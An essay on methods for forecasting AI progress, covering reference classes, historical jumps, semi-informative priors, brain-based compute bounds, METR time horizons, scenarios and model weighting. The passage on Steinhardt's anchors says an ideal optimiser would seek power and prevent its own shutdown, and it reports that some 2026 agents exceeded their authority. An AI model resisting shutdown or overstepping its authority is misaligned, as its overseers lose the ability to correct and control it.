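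Yudkowsky wondered how forecasts from trends and forecasts from causes had compared when the two conflicted, but he couldn't think of a historical case. The speed of computer chips is a partial one. Clock speeds rose with each generation of chips for decades, then nearly stopped rising in about 2004. Engineers had known since the 1970s that smaller transistors would leak current, and by 2001 the semiconductor industry was warning in its official roadmap that chipmakers might hit a wall as early as 2003. Yet the industry kept publishing clock speed targets in the roadmap that proved far too high, and didn't cut them sharply until 2007. Understanding the causes gave engineers good warning of the obstacle, but they couldn't tell whether someone would find a way round it.

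Both debaters also made a mistake that neither method prevented. They listed writing it by hand and copying a human brain into a computer as the two feasible routes to machine intelligence. Hanson expected brain copies first, and Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI first. Developers have since made the most capable systems in a third way, by training large neural networks.

### How often has technology jumped?

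A sudden advance in AI would be less surprising if other technologies had often advanced suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count such advances. The researchers looked for technologies that might qualify, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each candidate, they chose something measurable, such as the length of the longest bridge, and collected historical data on it.

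AI Impacts measured jumps in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted any jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and any of at least 100 years as a large one. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

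| Event | What improved | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy released for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
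| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 years |

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and all 14 came from ten events. Some famous inventions caused no discontinuity in the chosen measures. For example, penicillin caused none in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also had no discontinuities.

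How far ahead of the trend a past technology appears depends on what the researchers measured and which curve they fitted. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing steadily or exponentially. But warship sizes had been following a steeper curve that bent towards infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Apparently no one built a larger ship for another 40 years.

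*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in the speed of delivering a weapon, and Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted it. AI could produce the same pattern if it must reach a certain reliability before a hospital can use it.

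Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply sped up or slowed down at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should not expect the old rate to return.

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump. The researchers had looked specifically for jumps, so they call this figure at best a loose upper limit on the base rate for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in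 50, which he rounded up to about 10%.

Sempere put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year for a technology that ever has one. An ordinary technology then has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump over the next ten years. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having a jump to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, which gives between 5% and 6% over ten years, but he says he did not choose these increases in a principled way. He also notes that these rates might apply only while humans do the research.

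His list also has weaknesses. He classified most of the technologies himself after reading their Wikipedia entries, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A reader pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, cover a whole field, while others, such as condoms, cover one product. A broad field, such as AI, has more chances to contain a jump.

Another reader thought the exercise missed what matters, because with enough hindsight almost anything looks smooth on some graph. The growth of European ships does, but it was not smooth for the Aztecs. A government preparing for AI may care more about whether anyone in power saw a trend than about whether specialists could have. Still, the measure AI Impacts chose tests the narrower question of whether trend lines can be trusted, and they usually can, with rare and very large exceptions.

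### Seventy years of trying

A forecaster can also treat AI as its own reference class and count the years in which researchers have failed to build advanced AI. The field began with a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, so there had been 70 such years by the end of 2025.

The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for such records. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. It gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if we add one imaginary day on which the sun rose and one on which it didn't.

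For AI, a year of failure corresponds to a sunrise. After 70 years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is 71/72. If that year also ends in failure, the chance of failing the year after is 72/73, and so on. The chance of failing in all ten years is the product of the first ten fractions, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

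The rule has a serious flaw in that it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using it at the start of 1956 would have estimated a 1/2 probability of AI that year and a 10/11 probability within ten years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) aims to correct this flaw.

Davidson replaces the one half with a more sensible starting chance. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, and N years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is k/(X − 1 + N + k). With X at 300, N at 70 and k at 10, this is 10/379, or about 2.6%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 5.6%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 0.9%.

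Davidson chose the starting chance by considering reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The formula therefore still depends on the choice of reference class. The 70 years of failure hardly affect the answer when the starting chance is low, because someone who thought the task might take 300 years would have expected them. As Davidson points out, a very low forecast has to come mostly from an initial belief that AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

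Counting years also assumes that a year in 1960, when few people worked on AI, was as likely to produce advanced AI as a year today. Davidson instead tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort as one trial, and then each fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that computing power has doubled 30 times in the past 70 years and will double ten more times in the next ten years. Each past doubling took 2.3 years on average, so a chance of 1 in 300 per year becomes about 1 in 129 per doubling. The formula then gives 10/(128 + 30 + 10), or about 6%, more than twice the 2.6% from counting years. The estimate is higher because the next decade would bring a third as many doublings as the past 70 years in a seventh of the time.

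| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The table gives Davidson's estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance that by the end of 2036 AI will do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His 4% is higher than 2.6% only because it covers 16 years instead of ten. He combined the three definitions, gave some weight to the possibility that such AI can never exist, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

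A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the use of trials useless, because no clear event counts as a "first trial" and knowing its chance of success would not help us estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over how much time or effort AI will need, and says other ways of spreading it would give similar results. This answers the objection to the mathematics, but forecasters must still use judgment to choose the starting probability.

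Davidson describes the result as what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how much effort had gone into AI and whether it had succeeded. They would not know that computers can now write programs or hold a conversation. Davidson's 8% is a starting point, and a reader in 2026 who stopped there would be ignoring nearly everything people have learned about AI.

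### What counts as an outside view?

Hanson's growth modes, AI Impacts' jumps and Davidson's trials have all been called "outside view", though their methods have little in common. Kokotajlo wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* partly to answer someone who said that since nobody has ever seen AI take off, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the record of past cases would be far more useful if people had seen many such events.

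He guessed that only about 20% of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class. His lists of outside views and inside views also overlapped. Extending a trend was on the first list, and extending a trend with a reason for choosing it was on the second. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both. He recommended that people drop both phrases and name the method they are using, such as "trend extrapolation", "analogy", "deference" or "wild guess". He objected to giving all these methods the good reputation of reference classes, but not to the methods themselves.

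A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to stop using those words. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views helpful, thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse, and said it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. A reader who kept using both terms still agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view overstates the strength of the argument. Four transitions, spread over 600 million years and chosen after the fact, don't resemble the record of curriculum teams that Fox could recall.

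Luke Muehlhauser, another writer on AI forecasting, suggested the smaller change of saying "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view". This wording reminds people that someone chose the reference class and could have chosen another. He also advised forecasters to use several reference classes. If the classes lead to similar forecasts, the choice between them matters little. If the forecasts differ as widely as those based on electricity and Hanson's growth modes, the forecaster's range should be wide, and the forecaster can ask which difference between the classes is responsible.

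### Testing a comparison

A past case is a good comparison for AI if we can identify what caused its outcome and have a reason to think the same cause will operate on AI. Hanson's dates alone aren't enough, because they don't explain why growth sped up each time. His account of who gains from a transition is better because it offers a cause. He thought our form of life eliminated all its rivals, while farming and industry left smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly because rivals could copy farming and industrial methods more easily. A forecaster can check whether this cause applies to AI by recording how many months competitors take to match each leading model, and whether that lag is growing.

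It also helps to write down the rule for membership in the class before looking at the outcomes, and then to accept every case that fits. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that if AI belongs with ambitious technologies that might transform society, Davidson's prior for AI should also work for machines that read minds, or for medicine that extends life faster than people age. A forecaster who accepts 1 in 300 for AI but finds it absurd for mind reading is relying on something besides the class, and should say what.

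The remaining check is to look for similar cases that the comparison left out. Sempere did this for technological jumps, and the resulting list cut the rate from 32% to about 10%. The comparison with humans needs the same check. Elephants and some whales have larger brains than people, and Neanderthals had brains about the size of ours, but none of them took over the world, so brain size was evidently not enough. Anyone who argues from the rise of humans has to say what else made the difference, perhaps language or cooperation in large groups, and find out whether AI systems have it.

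## How can one forecast capabilities that have no precedent?

History can show how long electricity took to spread, but no machine has yet run a company or chosen a research programme, so forecasting when AI will do such work requires other evidence. Some forecasters reason from several starting points at once, and some treat the human brain as proof that a machine could do the work. Others extend a measured trend or write a scenario of the coming years.

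### Several anchors at once

Jacob Steinhardt expected larger AI systems to gain abilities that nobody had planned, so he could not rely on his inclination to extend trends. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he proposed reasoning from several "anchors", meaning things that broadly resemble future AI. He was not using the word to mean a source of bias, though any of these anchors can bias a forecaster.

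Current AI is the obvious anchor for a forecast, and Steinhardt thinks it is a good place to start. A forecaster anchoring on current AI in 2022 would have predicted language models that wrote better text. But this approach misses abilities that appear only in larger systems.

Human beings are another anchor. A forecaster can list what people do well and AI does badly, and predict that AI will eventually do those things too. Steinhardt's list included using tools such as search engines and software, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook, and pursuing a plan over months. Agents now routinely search the web and write programs, so the prediction about tools was right. But he gave no dates, because the comparison doesn't show how quickly an ability will arrive.

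Comparing AI with humans tempts people to credit it with human traits it may not have. Steinhardt calls the comparison's record mixed at best and dislikes relying on a single example. One reader replied that the comparison had done better than its critics admit, because the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks that need long training, much as people need schooling. Another pointed out that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify it, which nobody would have predicted from human eyesight. Both readers have a point, so it is safer to argue for each human trait separately than to accept or reject the whole comparison.

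Steinhardt's third anchor is a thought experiment about an ideal optimiser, a system that always finds the best way to achieve whatever its training rewards. Training a language model to produce likely text doesn't reward truth as such, so this reasoning predicts that the model will repeat popular falsehoods. Researchers had already reported this behaviour in 2021, so the prediction is more an explanation than a forecast. The same reasoning predicts that very capable systems will tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. In 2026 some agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authority, which fits this prediction, but a system that merely misjudged its instructions could have done the same.

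Steinhardt notes that real neural networks change smoothly during training and often apply what they learn to new cases in natural ways. The thought experiment is about an ideal optimiser and leaves out both facts, so it allows too many possibilities. Such reasoning also tends to get details wrong. Early versions involved one AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expects many systems with a range of abilities.

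He also imagines an AI that learns mostly from what it reads and tries while working, rather than in training. Developers shape a model's behaviour during training, which is slow, but an assistant that ran for months might change quickly in ways they had not shaped. A forecaster looking at the chatbots of 2022 would be unlikely to think of this. Researchers can look for early signs of it by comparing an agent's behaviour at the start and end of a long job.

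In *More Is Different for AI*, the summary of his series, Steinhardt writes that three anchors are much better than two. The anchors are most useful where they disagree. Suppose an AI's developer is about to shut it down. A 2022 chatbot would do nothing, a person would probably object, and an ideal optimiser would prevent the shutdown if it could, because it can't finish its task once it is off. The disagreement shows researchers what to test, but the anchors alone don't provide a probability or a date.

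### The brain as proof of possibility

For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from the brain. Brains do every cognitive task that people do, so the resources it took to produce one must be enough to produce a machine that does the same. Estimating those resources would give an upper limit on what developers need.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 operations. To match a person, a machine also needs as much data as a person takes in over that time, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The brain's algorithm must fit into much less than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to specify it. Evolution found it with a search of far fewer than 10^45 operations.

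By March 2025, when Erdil wrote, developers could match the brain's computing speed, the total computation it performs in a lifetime and, for most tasks, the amount of data it learns from. Their largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations about two years earlier. AI still could not do everything people do, so Erdil concluded that its algorithms were worse than the brain's in many areas. It was not known how much more computation developers would need to find better algorithms.

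Erdil estimated that they had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total so far. He had no simple way to narrow the range between that figure and 10^45, so he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same chance of being enough. There are 15 tenfold increases from 10^30 to 10^45. He expected the cumulative total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them, so the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10^26 makes it 3/19, or 16%.

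He then halved the 20% in case the model was wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more training and spread the cost of training over every copy of the model.

The 20% depends on an upper limit that other people have estimated very differently. Erdil's 10^45 is the amount of computation that could be done with the energy the Earth has received from the Sun, if each operation used the least energy that physics allows. Living things are much less efficient. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) repeats the calculation with the efficiency of the human body and gets 2 × 10^40. It also collects other estimates, which give the following chances if we keep Erdil's other assumptions and start from 10^30.

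| Upper limit (operations) | Where it comes from | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 | Sunlight, at the human body's efficiency | 29% |
| 10^41 | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 27% |
| 10^45 | Sunlight, at the physical limit | 20% |
| 10^47 | The 10^41 figure, raised a millionfold in case evolution on Earth was lucky | 18% |
| 10^60 | A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10% |

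The result depends more on assuming an even spread than on the limit. If the probability instead declines steadily from 10^30 to nothing at 10^45, the chance by 2030 is 36%. If it rises steadily from nothing at 10^30, the chance is 4%. The declining version seems more plausible because engineers can use mathematics and learn from their failures, while evolution searched blindly, so engineers will probably succeed well below the limit. But much of the computation in Erdil's total is used to train and run models with existing methods, not to search for better algorithms, so a thousandfold rise in computation could bring much less than a thousandfold rise in search.

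Oddly, the even spread also means that the chance of success per tenfold increase rises with each failure. If AI falls short in 2030, 12 tenfold increases remain, and the next three have a 25% chance of being enough. In Davidson's formula for years of failed research, by contrast, the yearly chance of success falls with each failure. Erdil's chance rises because he assumes that the search must succeed before a fixed limit.

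Comparing AI with the brain can also suggest which abilities AI will gain first. Erdil expects AI to catch up with people soonest where it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people an especially good algorithm. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so he expects AI to be good at science before it is good at manual tasks. By contrast, an influential study of jobs had treated a need for scientific skill as a reason to expect language models to affect a job less. AI's progress in mathematics supports Erdil's view, although the ease of checking mathematical answers could explain that progress just as well.

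### Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had built a much larger forecast on the same idea. According to Epoch AI's summary, she estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford it. AI is transformative if it changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Because nobody knows which biological quantity corresponds to training an AI, she used six and gave each a weight.

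| Starting point | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's learning up to the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A network as powerful as a brain, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
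| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | | 10% |

Feedback here means how much experience the network needs before a developer can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is up to about 17 minutes in the quick version, 12 days in the slower one, and 32 years in the slowest. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed her largest source of uncertainty. Her evolutionary figure assumes that, over 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's that performed 10^4 operations a second.

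To estimate when a developer could afford the training, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Her model gave transformative AI an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

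Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted that both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI would arrive by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. Yudkowsky notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about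 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps a second one after another, and may need far fewer steps in total.

He thought the evolutionary figure was a predictable overestimate. Nobody in 2006 could have said which method would replace a rerun of evolution, but researchers' knowledge grows, so somebody was likely to find one that needed less computation.

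This objection weakens a median date more than an upper limit. Epoch AI describes Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI and developers may find a better one sooner. Erdil's list of resources also withstands the objection, because he claims only that they would be enough. The objection does apply when he spreads probability below the limit, because he then needs some idea of how engineers' use of computation compares with evolution's.

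Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), found that she had predicted growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. But useful computation, which combines the quantity of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. A trillionfold increase takes less than 12 years at the actual rate, compared with about 22 at hers.

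Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year rather than the 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She wrote at the time that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

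Cotra's starting points spanned 13 orders of magnitude, but her model still understated the uncertainty because, as the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, she entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical.

Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander sees no such break as of 2026 and says AI progress has mostly remained smooth and measurable. He still credits Yudkowsky with a broader argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded early or because someone found better ones. Nobody can yet check the six starting points, because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI requires.

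### Extending a measured trend

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend in AI forecasting. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It then has an AI system attempt them all and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is one hour. The four hours are how long a person would take, and the system may finish in minutes.

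METR repeats this for many systems and plots their horizons against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon grows about threefold a year at that rate, and about tenfold a year at the pace METR measured in early 2026.

A system that can do a week's work (40 hours) needs a time horizon 50 times as long to do a year's work (2,000 hours), which takes 5.6 doublings. That is about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven months.

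The choice of tasks also affects the trend line. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The revision made the trend steeper even though the systems had not changed.

By then the best systems were finishing most of the tasks. If a system completes nearly all of them, the length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where the fitted curve has little data. With only five very long tasks, for example, one more success raises the score on them by 20 percentage points. In March METR (2026) reported that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curves cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons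 of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The lengths of the longest tasks are partly estimates of how long people would need, which makes the horizons of the best systems more uncertain.

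A steady trend can also speed up or slow down when its causes change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. The November figures showed no slowdown. A separate METR study found faster progress at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By October 2026, the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

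METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with great uncertainty. If that is right, AI's contribution to AI research has begun to change the trend, and neither the old rate nor the new one is a safe guide to the next few years. Outsiders can't properly examine METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

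### Tasks with no trend to extend

A time horizon describes only the kinds of task tested, so it can't show when AI will do a different kind of work. In METR's new tests, AI could do a week's work when a computer could check the result, but it struggled with some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

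Forecasters can't estimate a growth rate from scores that are all zero, and even low scores help little. Suppose AI completes 1% of a set of remote-work jobs this year and 4% next year. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% 32 years after the second test. But if the odds of success quadruple every year, the next scores are about 14%, 39%, 72% and 91%, with the last coming five years after the first test. Both forecasts fit the first two results. Erdil also objects to extending low scores in a straight line, and adds that good tests of remote work and robotics hardly existed when he wrote.

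The S-shaped curve isn't a safe default either, since AI may stay at 4% for a long time if no current method works for some part of the job. To choose between the two, a forecaster needs evidence about what makes the jobs hard, such as whether developers can score the results automatically and use the scores in training.

Even for work that AI already does, success on tests may not carry over to real tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to test design, which favours clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark over the messier work people do. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic,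 which had not published comparable detail.

Naam's findings are compatible with METR's if AI is improving quickly at checkable tasks and more slowly at the rest. A forecaster who uses the trend to predict the automation of whole jobs therefore has to estimate how much of each job a computer could check.

### Writing out a scenario

A scenario, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast or *AI 2027*, is a dated sequence of events. Unlike a line on a graph, it can show how technology, companies and governments affect one another.

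Writing out the sequence of events reveals assumptions that a date alone leaves hidden. A forecaster can predict advanced AI by 2030 without deciding who builds it, how much computing power they have, or how a rival government reacts, but a scenario writer has to decide all of these. Readers can then dispute a particular step. *AI 2027* gave figures for many of its steps, so its writers could grade those predictions one by one.

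Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 85% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all eight happen is only 27%. People tend to overlook this. In their 1974 paper on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 48% rather than 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the high chance of success in each draw.

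A story makes this worse by giving a reason for every step, so each added step can make it feel more convincing while making it less probable. A story can also become an anchor. Someone who has just read a gripping account of advanced AI arriving in 2027 may regard 2029 as a cautious forecast.

The improbability of a story is a poor reason to dismiss its ending. If five mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 5% chance and all end with AI doing most AI research, together they give that ending a 25% chance. Critics who find a weak step in *AI 2027* have shown that events probably won't follow that path, but they still have to consider other paths to the same ending.

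Narayanan and Kapoor object to making such forecasts at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe how the *AI 2027* team presses them for an equally concrete picture of 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of one as a defect. They answer that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", in which AI's own progress largely determines what happens, so a writer can work out the consequences step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions will choose between radically different futures, so there is no single path to work out. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

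Their objection is strong against a single story with one set of dates, especially where it describes politics, the least accurate part of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. It is weaker against scenarios in general, because a writer who agrees that choices matter can write several stories that branch at an election or a new law, and a government could use them to compare its options. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay also describes a world with far more advanced AI, though without dates. That is a forecast too, and it would be easier to test if it included dates for how slow adoption would proceed.

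Two people can also compare the same scenario with the same year and disagree about whether events are ahead of it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's finding about Anthropic as a sign that AI research is speeding up several months sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam concludes from OpenAI's data that AI is falling further behind the scenario on real tasks. Zvi is judging how fast models improve at Anthropic, while Naam is judging how long a job AI can finish reliably at OpenAI. A scenario can settle such a disagreement only if its writer says in advance which measurement would show it was wrong.

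### Which method suits which question

| Question | Most suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What new kinds of behaviour should researchers look for? | Several anchors | When the behaviour will appear, and how likely it is |
| Could a machine do this, and what is the most it could take? | The brain as proof of possibility | How far below that limit developers will succeed |
| When will AI do longer tasks of a kind it already does? | A measured trend | Changes of pace, and work that nobody can score |
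| What does a forecast assume, and what should we see first if it is right? | A written scenario | How likely the whole story is |

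## How can precedent and novelty be weighed in one forecast?

A forecaster who tries several of these methods can get forecasts that barely overlap. The history of electricity suggests decades of gradual change, while a model in which AI takes over AI research allows for much faster change. It is usually better to keep both, work out what each predicts, and estimate how likely each is to be right than to pick the more convincing one or settle on a figure in between.

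### Two models and their weights

In what we can call the precedent model, AI affects the economy as past technologies did. In the novelty model, it doesn't. Suppose we want the chance that AI will eliminate a tenth of office jobs within ten years. A forecaster gives the precedent model a weight of 0.8 and the novelty model 0.2, and thinks the chance is 5% if the precedent model is right and 40% if the novelty model is right. (All these numbers are invented.) The combined forecast is:

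0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 4% + 8% = 12%

Two thirds of the 12% comes from the novelty model, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Raising that model's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 3.5 percentage points to the forecast, while changing the 5% to 6% would add less than one.

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that its model gave to that evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the novelty model made the evidence three times as likely as the precedent model did, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.8 and 0.6, or about 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling, and the forecast rises to about 20%. If the precedent model made the evidence three times as likely, the novelty model's weight falls to about 0.08 and the forecast to just under 8%.

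An observation that was equally likely under both models doesn't change their weights, however impressive it is. Repeated observations count separately only if they are independent. Three independent observations, each three times as likely under the novelty model, would raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.87, but three test records set by the same language model count for little more than one.

In their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that looking for a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Weighting the two views' predictions avoids this because each model keeps its own assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a good reason to keep a separate novelty model instead of just widening the range around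 a forecast based on precedent.

### When the average misleads

Suppose the precedent model predicts economic growth of 2% a year and the novelty model predicts 20%. With weights of 80% and 20%, the average is 5.6%, which neither model predicts. A government that planned for 5.6% would be badly prepared whichever model was right, so the forecaster should report both predictions and their weights.

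Averaging probabilities can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the loss of office jobs would cost $100 billion, and a government can spend $8 billion on retraining that would prevent the whole loss if there are new jobs for people to move to. At the averaged probability of 12%, retraining seems to save $12 billion on average. But in the novelty model AI can do the new jobs too, so retraining fails. It prevents the loss only in the precedent model, which contributes four of the 12 percentage points, so the average saving is $4 billion, half the cost of retraining.

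A fund that supported displaced workers whether or not they found new jobs would be useful under either model. If it also cost $8 billion and prevented the same loss, the full 12% would apply, and the fund would be worth having because its expected saving would be $12 billion. A government that considered only the likelier model would use 5%, expect to save $5 billion, and reject the fund.

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If nine equally credible models put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the average is about 5%, although the risk is probably 0.1%. Someone who has to bet today should still use the 5%, but if they can wait, they should see the whole spread, because it shows how much they could gain by finding out which model is right.

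### The chance that the model is wrong

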